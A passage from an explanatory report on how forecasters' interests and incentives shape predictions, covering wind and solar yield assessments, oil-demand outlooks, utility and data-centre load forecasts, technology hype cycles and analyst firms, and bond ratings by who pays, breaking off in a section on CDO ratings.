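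Other errors came from the models. Natural Power's *Solar energy yield assessments methods validation* (2024) lists several losses that forecasters had missed, including shade from nearby hills and time that trackers spend in a safe position during high winds. Another is clipping, which occurs when panels produce more power than the inverter can handle. If an inverter can deliver 100 units, and the panels produce 120 for half an hour and 60 for the next half, the hourly average is 90, so a model that uses hourly data predicts no loss. The plant actually delivers 100 and then 60, an average of 80. This error always makes the forecast too high, even if nobody deliberately inflates it.

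Forecasters might have found such mistakes sooner if they had seen more results, and without that feedback even an honest engineer could repeat an error for years. Wind Systems' *The State of Wind Farm Underperformance Syndrome* reports that companies did not share performance results with the outside engineers who had assessed the farms. NREL's *Wind Plant Performance Prediction Benchmark Phase 1* likewise refers to the industry's "historical opposition to sharing data".

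Financial incentives may have affected which forecasting errors were corrected. A developer might lose a loan if the forecast is too low, and will probably ask the engineer to recheck it. The developer gets the loan if the forecast is too high, and if they then sell the plant, someone else discovers the error. Owners who keep their plants have more reason to investigate, and Matsui credits one of them, the American energy company NextEra, with publishing a finding that hourly solar models overestimate output.

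## Long-range energy outlooks and the interests of their publishers

Energy outlooks are reports, usually annual, on how much energy the world may use over the next few decades and which fuels will supply it. They take much longer to check than a wind farm's forecast, which can be compared with the farm's metered output within a few years. Governments and investors use outlooks to decide what to build, and some of the best-known ones come from companies and countries that sell oil.

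### Forecasts, projections and scenarios built backwards

A forecast describes what its publisher expects to happen. ExxonMobil's *Global Outlook* counts as one because the company presents it as its "view to 2050" and a foundation of its business plan.

A projection depends on its assumptions. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which oil-importing countries founded in 1974, publishes two kinds that differ in the policies they assume. Evans (2026) explains them in *IEA*, written for the climate website Carbon Brief. The current-policies scenario counts only policies that are already law or in force. The stated-policies scenario adds policies that governments have firmly developed but not yet brought into force. The agency also publishes a scenario that starts from the goal of net-zero emissions in 2050 and works out what would have to change to get there. This scenario doesn't predict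 whether the goal will be met.

Conditional projections are hard to score. Suppose an agency projects oil demand of 110 million barrels a day under current policies, governments then tighten fuel standards, and demand turns out to be 100 million. The agency can fairly say that its condition did not hold, but it could say the same if its model was bad.

Readers often drop the condition anyway. In the IEA's current-policies scenario of November 2025, oil demand reaches 113 million barrels a day in 2050. Baird Maritime's *OPEC sees no sign of peak in global oil demand* reported that the IEA said demand "will hit" that level. A publisher can therefore change the headlines by choosing which scenarios to include, without changing its model.

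### Oil demand in 2050

The table compares outlooks from 2025 and 2026. OPEC's figure comes from S&P Global's *OPEC hikes 2050 oil demand forecast again* (2026), the IEA's from Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025) and BP's from MyFinanceReporter's *Energy Transition Slows as BP Pushes Back Oil Demand Peak* (2025). Rystad Energy's *Oil demand outlook* (2026) provides a comparison from a consultancy that sells research to oil producers but doesn't produce oil itself.

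| Publisher | Basis | Demand in 2050 (million barrels a day) | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEC, June 2026 | Forecast | 124 | No peak |
| IEA, November 2025 | Current policies | 113 | No peak |
| ExxonMobil, February 2026 | Forecast | About 105 | Slightly above today |
| Rystad Energy, September 2026 | Main published path | 88 | Peaks at 107.5 in 2030 |
| BP, September 2025 | Existing policies and pledges | 83 | Peaks at 103.4 in 2030 |
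| BP, September 2025 | Warming below 2°C | 34 | Peaks in 2025 |

The table has no row for Shell because it does not present any of its scenarios as a forecast. Its 2025 set contained two scenarios that explored where events might lead and one that worked backwards from net-zero emissions. The IEA's stated-policies scenario, in which demand peaks around 2030, would sit below its current-policies scenario.

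OPEC's place at the top fits its interests. Its members depend on oil for much of their government income, as News Times' *OPEC sticks to robust oil demand outlook, sees no peak to 2050* (2026) notes. OPEC does foresee a peak in a competitor's output, placing the high point of American shale in 2025, according to Energy Connects' *OPEC Sees No Peak Oil Demand as Energy Security Beats Climate*.

The pattern does not hold among the forecasts below OPEC's. ExxonMobil and BP both earn their money mainly from oil and gas, yet ExxonMobil's figure is about 27% higher than BP's, which is also lower than the consultancy's. Equinor, an oil company controlled by the Norwegian state, is also more pessimistic about its own product than simple self-interest would predict. Its *Energy Perspectives 2026* (2026) includes two scenarios in which fossil fuel demand falls by 16% and 43% between 2023 and 2050.

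Some of the differences come from definitions. ExxonMobil, for example, leaves biofuels out of its chart of oil demand. Publishers even disagree about how much oil the world uses now. OPEC put 2025 demand at 105.1 million barrels a day, while BP put it at about 102 million. It helps to compare changes in demand instead of levels. OPEC expects demand to grow by about 8 million barrels a day between 2025 and 2030, while BP expects growth of about 1 million. That gap is too large to come from definitions, and it can be checked against actual demand in about four years. After 2030, BP and Rystad nearly agree, with declines from the peak of 20% and 18%.

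Oil demand forecasts for 2026 are providing a quicker test. In August 2026, after the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz had disrupted oil supplies, the IEA expected demand to fall by 1.6 million barrels a day that year, according to Gulf News' *Global oil demand expected to decline by 1.6 mb/d in 2026*. In October, OPEC still expected a rise of 0.2 million, as Enerdata's *OPEC sees global oil demand growth at 0.2 mb/d in 2026* (2026) reports. One year's result won't show bias in either organisation, but a long run of such disagreements would.

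Oil producers also have conflicting interests in high forecasts. High forecasts reassure shareholders and lenders and help persuade governments that new fields are necessary. But they also encourage competitors to drill, and too much drilling lowers the price. A producer that believed its own inflated figures would waste money on fields it didn't need.

### Strategy and outlook at BP

BP's outlooks can be compared before and after the company's interests changed. In August 2020, BP said it would cut its oil and gas output by 40% within a decade. Its outlook the next month showed oil demand levelling off or falling in every scenario. BP later weakened the target, and in February 2025 it abandoned the strategy and raised its spending on oil and gas. That September, it moved its forecast of peak oil demand from 2025 to 2030, citing slower progress in energy efficiency, according to BNN Bloomberg's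 *BP postpones oil demand peak prediction to 2030 from 2025* (2025).

BP's outlook has tended to suit its strategy. ExxonMobil's higher forecast also supported its plans to raise production, according to Reuters' *Exxon forecasts 2050 oil demand to match today’s, 25% above BP estimate* (2024). But a company should base its strategy on what it expects to happen, so the outlook may have shaped the strategy. Other forecasters also raised their figures when BP did, so new information is a good explanation for at least part of BP's change.

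### Whose downside?

For an oil company's investors, the downside scenario is weak oil demand. ExxonMobil publishes one based on the average of 306 scenarios in which warming probably stays below 2°C, taken from a database that supports the United Nations' climate reports. In it, oil demand in 2050 is 65 million barrels a day, almost twice the figure in BP's similarly named scenario. BP's scenario assumes that emissions fall by about 90% by 2050, which is probably faster than in most of the 306.

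An average understates the downside, because many of the scenarios behind it must be worse for the company. ExxonMobil also uses the figure to argue for more drilling. The company estimates that without new investment, output from existing fields would fall by about 15% a year, leaving the world with less than 50 million barrels a day by 2030, according to DieselNet's *ExxonMobil releases Global Outlook through 2050* (2026). The argument may be right, since old fields do decline, but an investor who wants to know how badly the company could do needs a lower figure and its probability. Most outlooks, like companies' internal scenarios, leave out the probability.

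### How past outlooks turned out

Old energy outlooks had large errors even when their publishers did not sell fuel. In *What Can History Teach Us?*, Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) compared forecasts of American energy use in 2000, many of them from the 1970s, with actual use, which was at the very bottom of the forecast range. The forecasters had assumed that decades of rapid growth would continue and did not foresee how strongly higher prices would encourage people to save energy.

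Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Prediction Intervals Improve Energy Forecasting*, studied the US government's annual energy outlook, which includes alternative scenarios around a reference case. They found that a bell curve built from the errors in earlier editions described the uncertainty better than those scenarios did. This suggests that public forecasters, too, are poor at imagining how wrong they could be, and that their past errors are a better guide.

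The IEA's worst known error was about solar power. Metayer, Breyer and Fell (2015) found that the agency's 2010 outlook projected about 180 gigawatts of global solar capacity in 2024. The world passed that level in early 2015 and had roughly ten times as much by the end of 2024. Fell is a former Green politician who campaigned for solar subsidies, but that doesn't change the capacity figures.

The agency replied to such criticism that its scenarios were not forecasts, since they included only existing or planned policies, and that countries later introduced more generous ones. This is a fair defence of a single edition, but a weaker one of a long series in which projected yearly installations kept levelling off near their then-current rate while actual installations kept growing.

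Academic modellers made a similar mistake about cost. *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and none exceeded 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year.

Commercial funding is a poor explanation for the error in these projections, because no rival of a solar company was paying for them. The modellers seem to have treated solar panels, which are cheap and mass-produced, like power stations, and then been slow to change their minds. The error still hid a downside from some readers, such as investors in European coal or gas plants, for whom rapid solar growth was the bad outcome. The world's most influential outlook gave that outcome almost no weight.

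Greenpeace, which wanted solar power to succeed, published scenarios that were more accurate. Events went the way it hoped, as they did for Ito's yen importers, so this accuracy is weak evidence of whether its interest shaped the scenarios.

### What ExxonMobil's scientists projected

ExxonMobil's climate research makes it possible to compare a company's private and public views. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) collected every global temperature projection that the company's scientists reported in internal documents and scientific papers between 1977 and 2003. Some projections came from the company's own models and others from outside research.

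The researchers then compared the projections with later temperatures and found that 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the test. On average they implied warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, about what independent scientists were projecting at the time. One test allowed for emissions that may have differed from those assumed in the projections, which separates errors about the climate from errors about the economy.

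In public, the company emphasised doubt. Around the turn of the century, its chief executive, Lee Raymond, dismissed climate projections as speculation or as based on unproven models. Supran and Oreskes (2017) had earlier classified 187 of the company's documents. About four-fifths of the internal documents and scientific papers that took a position accepted that humans were warming the climate, while about four-fifths of the newspaper advertisements on the subject expressed doubt.

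ExxonMobil replied in 2023 that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions. It has also objected that the earlier study combined Exxon with Mobil, a separate company until 1999 that had placed many of the advertisements. The objection is reasonable, because one company's advertisements can't contradict another's research, but Supran and Oreskes later reported that Exxon and Mobil had each misled the public. The Rockefeller Family Fund, which has campaigned against ExxonMobil, helped pay for their work.

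In its 2023 reply, ExxonMobil also quoted a New York judge who had praised its employees' diligence. That case, decided in 2019, is more relevant to energy outlooks than the climate projections are. New York's attorney general accused the company of telling investors it assumed one future cost of carbon emissions while using a lower one in internal planning. The company said it used one figure to estimate world energy demand and the other to estimate the costs of particular projects. The judge found that the state had not proved the company misled investors.

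ExxonMobil's record on climate shows that a firm can hold a sound forecast and publicise something else. It is less clear that managers hid the forecast, since the company's scientists published some of their results in journals. The record also does not show that ExxonMobil biases its oil outlook. The climate projections had little bearing on which wells to drill the next year, but an error in expected oil demand would cost the company money.

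### American pressure on the IEA

Governments also put pressure on forecasters. The IEA is funded by its members, and the United States contributes the most, according to Oman Observer's *Oil & Gas demand to grow until 2050, peak around 2030*. In the IEA's 2024 outlook, oil demand peaked before 2030 in all three scenarios. Asianet Newsable's *IEA reverses tone on fossil fuels, sees oil demand climbing till 2050* reports that Chris Wright, the Trump administration's energy secretary, called the idea of a peak "nonsensical" and that Republicans threatened to withdraw American funding.

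In November 2025 the agency revived its current-policies scenario, last used in 2019, which showed no peak. A Reuters columnist interpreted this as a political concession in *IEA’s bullish oil outlook is a nod to Trump* (The Star, 2025). The agency said the scenario was worth returning to now that the world had moved past the pandemic.

There was a good case for the scenario, whoever asked for it. NCEA, an American think tank that had criticised the 2024 outlook, argues in *Return of Realism* (2026) that every earlier scenario assumed governments would achieve their energy goals, so none described the path the world was on. A reader worried about climate change should want that path in the outlook too, because it is the downside scenario for the public. Evans objects that freezing policy amounts to assuming that governments everywhere drop their plans.

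AGSI, a research institute in Washington that studies the Gulf states, disputes that the agency reversed itself, because the peak had appeared under a different scenario. Demand still peaked around 2030 under stated policies, though NCEA notes that this peak was later and higher than in the previous outlook. This was partly due to slower adoption of electric cars, which Bloomberg Law's *IEA Now Says Oil Consumption Could Keep Growing to 2050* (2025) identifies as the main cause of the higher current-policies figures. Besides complaining about the forecast, the US administration had changed the underlying conditions by cutting support for electric cars.

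The timing makes American influence on the choice of scenarios plausible, but the agency's conduct since then does not suggest that it gave in completely. Its November 2026 outlook kept both the current-policies and net-zero scenarios. Evans reports that the main scenarios changed little despite the Hormuz crisis, and that a new case showed oil and gas declining more steeply if governments respond strongly to the crisis. The agency's director, Fatih Birol, said the crisis was "turbocharging" the switch to electricity.

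### Electricity demand and data centres

An investor-owned electric utility in the United States usually earns a regulated return on what it builds. If it spends $1 billion on a power station, funds half of that with shareholders' money, and is allowed to earn 10% on that half, the station adds about $50 million to its first-year profit. Once the regulator has approved the station, customers pay for it even if they turn out not to need it. In 1962, Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described this incentive to build too much. A high forecast of demand is the simplest way to justify construction.

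The forecasts have tended to be high. *Long Term Load Forecasting Accuracy in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning* (Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues, 2018) compared mid-2000s plans from 12 utilities in the western United States with later demand. Most of the utilities had overestimated both total consumption and the yearly peak.

The recession that began in 2007 explains some of the shortfall in demand, and economists rarely forecast recessions either. Planners also have a legitimate reason to aim high. If a shortage costs society four times as much as an equal surplus, the best plan has a one-in-five chance of falling short of demand. Demand would then be lower than planned four years in five, even if the underlying forecast were unbiased. Publicly owned utilities have the same reason to avoid blackouts but no shareholders to reward, so comparing their errors with those of private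 utilities would be a better test of how the profit motive affects forecasts.

Data centres have now made electricity demand much harder to predict, and some earlier estimates of the internet's electricity use were too high. In 1999 Mark Mills argued in a report for the Greening Earth Society, a group backed by the coal industry, that the internet already used about 8% of American electricity. He and a co-author suggested in *Forbes* that the digital economy might soon use half of the country's supply. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that Mills had overstated the internet's use about eightfold. Even in 2010, data centres used only around 2% of American electricity.

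Data centres' electricity use has grown since then. The same laboratory estimated in 2024 that they had used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% in 2028. Utilities' forecasts rose even faster. According to the consultancy Grid Strategies, their combined five-year forecast of growth in peak demand went from 23 gigawatts in 2022 to 166 in 2025. If the new forecasts are roughly right, the old ones were far too low, even though utilities had an incentive to forecast high.

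Utilities' forecasts of data-centre demand are probably too high. Grid Strategies found in 2025 that utilities expected about 90 gigawatts of new demand from data centres by 2030, while analysts who follow the technology industry expected about 65. London Economics calculated the same year that meeting the demand in American forecasts would require about 90% of the world's expected supply of new AI chips. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposes many new gas plants, paid for that report, so the funder's interest was opposed to the utilities'. The report's method is still a useful check, because chip production limits how many data centres can open.

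Much of the excess may come from customers' requests for power. Developers often ask several utilities to supply a single data centre and then build where they can get power first, so several forecasts count the same project. Developers also ask for more power than they need. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, found that data centres had typically drawn about half of the power requested for them, and reduced its forecast accordingly.

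In 2025, Ohio's regulator approved rules requiring large new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, even if they don't use it. The utility's list of proposed projects then shrank from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Some of the missing projects may have been genuine ones that moved to states with easier terms, but the original list probably overstated demand too.

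## Technology market forecasts and hype cycles

Utilities' plans for data centres depend partly on how fast new technologies spread, and several hundred firms sell forecasts of this. In *How Industry Analysts Shape the Digital Future*, Pollock and Williams describe a $6 billion industry led by the American company Gartner.

### Who buys the forecasts

Analyst firms such as Gartner and IDC sell subscriptions, advice and conference tickets to both buyers and vendors of technology. Organisations deciding which software or equipment to buy lose money if a forecast is too optimistic, while vendors can use a high forecast to impress investors.

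Gartner says its independence lets it give unbiased advice. Influencer Relations agrees in its guide for vendors, *Four expectations you need when interacting with Gartner*, that commercial relationships have little effect on the firm's analysts, because Gartner cares about buyers, not suppliers.

Consultancies such as McKinsey often give their market forecasts away and earn money if a company reads about a trillion-dollar market and hires them to plan for it. Vendors also commission forecasts. In June 2017, Intel published an estimate by the research firm Strategy Analytics that driverless vehicles would create a "passenger economy" worth $7 trillion by 2050. Three months earlier, Intel had agreed to pay about $15 billion for Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology.

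### Careful rankings and loose predictions

Analyst firms take more care over some predictions than others. Pollock and Williams (2010), in *The business of expectations*, studied Gartner's influence at an English council and observed Gartner's analysts at industry conferences. A senior analyst told them that 16 or 17 people might review a controversial piece of research before publication. Gartner's vendor rankings can decide who wins a contract, so the firm has to be able to defend them. The council dropped one software supplier soon after Gartner's analysts said they had never heard of it, even though another Gartner analyst then met the supplier and was impressed.

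Broad predictions got much less protection. At one conference, a Gartner analyst reread his old forecasts to an audience of more than 200 people. In 1996 he had predicted that distance learning would be mainstream on 80% of campuses by 2001. About ten years later, very few people raised their hands to say it had happened. The audience also laughed at his prediction that Western Governors University, an online institution, would have a dramatic impact on higher education.

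Pollock and Williams call bold technology forecasts "visions let loose". These forecasts attract interest, and the firm that makes them seems to lose little when they fail, so it may have little reason to dwell on how the technology might disappoint. But the audience that laughed at one such forecast may have dismissed it too early, because Western Governors University now has more than 150,000 students.

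Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Gordon Moore predicted in the 1960s that chips would keep getting more powerful, and chip makers believed him and kept paying for the research that made it happen. So if an optimistic technology forecast comes true, that doesn't prove the forecaster weighed the risks properly.

### The hype cycle

Gartner's best-known forecasting tool is a chart that the analyst Jackie Fenn introduced in 1995. It plots expectations of a technology against time. Gartner divides the curve into five stages:

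| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Innovation trigger | A possible breakthrough attracts publicity, often before anyone has a usable product |
| Peak of inflated expectations | Publicity produces some success stories, often alongside many failures |
| Trough of disillusionment | Trials disappoint, interest fades and some producers fail |
| Slope of enlightenment | Improved products appear and more companies pay for trials |
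| Plateau of productivity | Mainstream adoption takes off |

Gartner's hype cycle combines a bell curve of excitement with an S-curve of the technology's performance. Excitement rises and then falls, while performance improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Because the S-curve always rises eventually, the chart shows a recovery for every technology on it. Gartner can label a technology as likely to become obsolete before it reaches the plateau, but the line has no branch for permanent failure.

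That omission matters more if buyers use the chart to time their purchases. Fenn first meant the chart as a warning to buyers, according to *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, a chapter of the 2026 book *After Hype*. By 2003, Linden and Fenn's *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* also offered it as a guide to when a company should adopt a technology. The chapter describes how the trough came to look like an opportunity for buyers who could move before their competitors, but buying then makes sense only if the technology recovers.

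### How many technologies follow the curve

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined Gartner's energy and utility charts from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. They compared Gartner's treatment of three of them (tidal power, solar panels and a method of turning coal into gas before burning it) with counts of news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticised Gartner's approach and recommended putting a mathematical model behind the curve. Without one, analysts place each technology by judgement, and others can't easily show that a placement is wrong. But three technologies are too few to estimate how often the curve holds. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, reviewed other researchers' empirical studies and found inconsistent evidence for the curve.

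Larger counts suggest that the full cycle is unusual. In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles*, the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly emerging-technology charts from 2000 to 2016. Of more than 200 technologies, over 50 appeared in only one year. Only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, moved through the stages roughly as predicted. *The Economist* estimated in August 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through disappointment to widespread use, and that six in ten of the technologies that fall into the trough never recover.

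Gartner's analysts have said that they now remove technologies after three years at most to make room for new ones, so a technology can disappear from the chart without having failed. Few technologies could complete the cycle that quickly. The analysts also avoid moving a technology backwards, because that would mean admitting a mistake, although they did so with two kinds of AI service in 2024. The charts are therefore a poor record of what happened to each technology. *The Economist*'s figure of six in ten is also rough, but even if the true figure is three in ten, a buyer who treats the trough as a passing phase is ignoring a large risk.

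### Fifty billion connected devices

In 2010 the chief executive of Ericsson predicted that 50 billion devices would be connected to the internet by 2020. Cisco published the same figure a year later. Both companies sell networking equipment and stood to gain if customers built networks for that many devices. The research firm IoT Analytics estimated that about 21.7 billion devices, including phones and computers, were connected in 2020.

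Cisco started from 12.5 billion devices in 2010, so it assumed growth of about 15% a year. If both counts are right, the number actually grew by about 6% a year. Over ten years, that difference made the forecast 2.3 times the actual number.

In a growing market, a forecast that overestimates the market's size in a given year also predicts that size too early. If the number of devices grows by 10% a year after 2020, it will pass 50 billion around 2029. Cisco could then say that its forecast of 50 billion by 2020 was right except for being nine years early, but a company that had built a factory to meet that demand in 2020 might fail before the demand arrived.

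Gartner doesn't sell network equipment, yet it made almost the same error. In 2013 it forecast 26 billion connected devices for 2020, excluding phones, tablets and computers. IoT Analytics counted 11.7 billion on a similar definition, so Gartner's forecast was 2.2 times that number. Some of Gartner's customers sell equipment, but the comparison suggests that a forecaster can be this wrong without a direct interest in the sales.

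### Driverless cars

Forecasts of driverless cars mostly set dates that were too early. The research firm IHS Automotive predicted in 2014 that annual sales of self-driving cars would reach about 230,000 in 2025. In 2016 Ford promised large numbers of driverless vehicles for ride services by 2021. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. But in late 2025 Waymo, the leading American operator, had only about 2,500 cars.

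Driverless cars did eventually work, but adoption remains well behind the forecasts of mass use. By 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to *Fortune*, compared with the roughly 270 million trips and deliveries a week that Uber's drivers and couriers were completing in late 2025.

A delay can be a downside scenario even when the technology succeeds. An investor who wants a return of 15% a year can pay about $500 million today for $1 billion in five years, but only about $250 million for $1 billion in ten. Many investors also can't keep funding a project for that long. Ford and Volkswagen shut down Argo AI, the driverless-car company they both backed, in 2022.

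### The metaverse

In October 2021 Facebook renamed itself Meta and promised to build the "metaverse", a loose term for shared virtual worlds. The next year McKinsey estimated that the metaverse could generate up to $5 trillion by 2030, and the bank Citi put the potential market at $8 trillion to $13 trillion. These estimates are hard to score because forecasters disagreed about what to count. Online shopping made up around half of McKinsey's total. "Up to $5 trillion" also includes no central or low estimate, so a market of $100 billion would not strictly contradict it.

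In February 2022, Gartner predicted that by 2026 a quarter of people, about two billion, would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse. Roblox, a gaming platform and one of the closest things to a popular metaverse, had about 150 million daily users in late 2025. Meta's headset and virtual-worlds division took in about $2.2 billion in 2022 and slightly less in 2024, when it lost $17.7 billion. Forecasters greatly overestimated the metaverse's size, and they also seem to have been wrong about the direction of Meta's sales.

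### Wrong in other directions

In 2011 Gartner and IDC both predicted that Microsoft's share of smartphone sales would rise from about 5% to about 20% by 2015. Instead it fell below 3%. A general wish to please vendors doesn't explain this error, because overestimating Microsoft's share meant underestimating the combined share of its competitors, and analyst firms want to sell to them too.

Commercially funded forecasts can also be far too low, and for AT&T the bad outcome was a boom it had not prepared for. *The Economist* later recounted how AT&T asked McKinsey in the early 1980s to estimate how many mobile phones would be in use by 2000. McKinsey estimated about 900,000, and AT&T stayed out of the market. By 2000 more than 100 million were in use in the United States alone, and AT&T had spent over $11 billion to buy its way back in.

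These cases are famous because the forecasts failed badly, so they aren't evidence of how often technology forecasts fail. Measuring that requires collecting forecasts before looking at how they turned out.

### What the accuracy studies measured

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a significant effect on accuracy. Short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Driverless cars fit this pattern, since experts were right that the technology would arrive but wrong about the date.

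More surprisingly, the forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, which suggests that forecasters are not generally optimistic about dates. But a comparison limited to events that have happened will miss some of the most premature predictions, because nobody can measure how early a forecast was until the event happens.

Fye and colleagues did not report accuracy by who paid for the forecast. Their closest comparison is between government documents and other sources, which had similar success rates. This is only weak evidence that commercial funding makes little difference, because the other sources may not all have been commercial. Many forecasts were also difficult to score, and New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) stresses the paper's warning against forecasts without dates, measures or testable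 events.

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that a panel rated fewer than half of these forecasts as good and timely, but that about 80% of those for computers and communication were correct. Technology analysts mostly cover these fields, which may be among the easier ones to predict, at least for whether an invention will appear, not how much money it will make.

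Futurists who grade themselves report better results. The blog Andy Hinesight gives a score of about 67% for its author and colleagues, and says the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78%. These futurists may have made easier predictions, but wind consultancies that checked their own work also found smaller errors than outsiders did.

### Selling warnings

Analyst firms also make money from bad news. In June 2025 Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their "agentic AI" projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear benefits or poor control of risks. These projects use AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Although Gartner depends on vendors' goodwill, it also estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors claiming to sell such systems actually did.

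The 40% cancellation forecast suits a firm that advises buyers, though, since a worried customer has more reason to pay for help in choosing. In the same announcement, the firm was optimistic about the technology itself, predicting that AI agents would make at least 15% of everyday work decisions by 2028, up from none in 2024. The two predictions are compatible, and together they encourage companies to invest in AI agents but take advice first. The 40% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of ordinary software projects companies cancel.

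Gartner's analysts are often blunt about vendors in private. *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype* quotes one who called some vendors' claims "lies". In 2015, when car makers and technology companies were making some of their boldest promises, Gartner placed driverless cars at the peak of inflated expectations. Buyers who took that placement seriously would have been better prepared for the delays than those who believed Ford's promises.

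### Whether fees cause the optimism

There is very little evidence that fees make technology forecasts more optimistic. Researchers have compared share analysts who cover the same company, some at banks that do business with it and some at banks that don't, but no comparable study seems to exist for technology markets. The high forecasts could come from fees, but also from enthusiasm, from extending a few years of rapid growth too far, or from journalists who repeat the largest figure they can find.

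Accusations about fees mostly concern rankings. NetScout, which makes network-monitoring software, sued Gartner in 2014, alleging that it had been ranked poorly because it did not buy enough of Gartner's services. Connecticut's Supreme Court ruled for Gartner in 2020 because the rankings were protected opinions, so it did not have to decide whether money had influenced them. Pollock and Williams saw a different complaint in an angry e-mail from a manager at a large software company, who said that correcting an analyst's mistakes had only made the analyst more hostile. That vendor evidently felt unable to secure a good review, but one e-mail is little evidence about other vendors.

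A better test would compare an analyst firm's forecasts across many markets, some where vendors spend heavily on its services and some where they spend little. If fees influence the forecasts, those for the high-spending markets should be more optimistic, even after allowing for how fast each market was already growing. Outsiders would struggle to run this test because Gartner reserves its hype-cycle research for paying clients and analyst firms rarely reveal how much each vendor pays them.

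## The same question under different payers

Some rating agencies charge the companies that issue bonds and others charge investors, so bond ratings allow a comparison that technology forecasts don't. A rating is also almost entirely a forecast of the downside. An agency that rates a bond AAA, the top grade, predicts that the borrower will almost certainly repay. If forecasts follow the payer's interest, agencies that charge issuers should rate bonds too highly, and forecasters whose payers gain from bad news should be too gloomy.

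### Standard & Poor's starts charging issuers

Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. Between those dates, issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. Moody's ratings were higher while only Moody's charged issuers. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose until the gap disappeared. Good news about the issuers can't explain the rise in S&P's ratings, because it should have raised Moody's ratings as well.

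S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and saved an issuer $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. The benefit was limited to bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

The innocent explanation is that companies may tell an agency more once they are its clients. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found support for this in the same period. The more optimistic issuer-paid ratings predicted higher profits later, and after the change issuer-paid agencies improved at predicting defaults relative to investor-paid ones. Some of S&P's earlier ratings may therefore have been too low. Better information is a weaker explanation for the link with fees,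 because the issuers that pay most are usually large companies that investors already know a lot about. Both explanations could be partly right, in which case the switch to issuer payment made the ratings more favourable and more accurate.

### Ratings that investors pay for

Egan-Jones, a small American rating agency, built its business on charging investors. In *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating*, Xia (2014) compared S&P's ratings of companies before and after Egan-Jones began covering them. S&P's ratings responded more to changes in credit risk after the coverage began. Markets also reacted more to S&P's rating changes, according to the CFA Institute's 2014 digest of the study, which has the same title.

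S&P may have feared embarrassment if a competitor spotted trouble first. Competition seems to have restrained share analysts too, since they became more optimistic when a merger removed a rival. But *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* reports that managers also disclosed more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their company, especially where issuer-paid agencies tended to inflate ratings. S&P's own coverage had no such effect. So S&P's ratings might have improved simply because it had more information.

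Investors also have a stake in the ratings they pay for. Insurers and banks often have to hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so an investor who wants a high yield may welcome a generous rating on a risky bond. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Those upgrades could have been deserved, because yields often jump when investors panic and some of the companies then recover. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) also concludes that investors' preferences are likely to bias the ratings they pay for, although scrutiny from a company's other investors can counteract this.

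The agencies' overall strictness does not clearly depend on who pays them. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P, which charges issuers, rated corporate bonds more strictly and more accurately than Egan-Jones, which charges investors. Fitch, which also charges issuers, was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate.

A rating agency's owners can influence its ratings, as can its customers. Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's rated companies in which these two shareholders had important investments more favourably than S&P did. Issuers paid both agencies, so the conflict of interest this creates doesn't explain the difference.

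### More AAA than the model allowed

The most expensive rating failures were on collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO is a pool of loans or bonds that a bank divides into slices. Losses hit the bottom slice first and the top slice last, so the top slice can be much safer than the loans behind it. The bank wants the AAA slice to be large because investors accept less interest on it. If, under a rating agency's model, losses above 37% of the pool are as unlikely as a AAA bond defaulting, the top 63% can be rated AAA.

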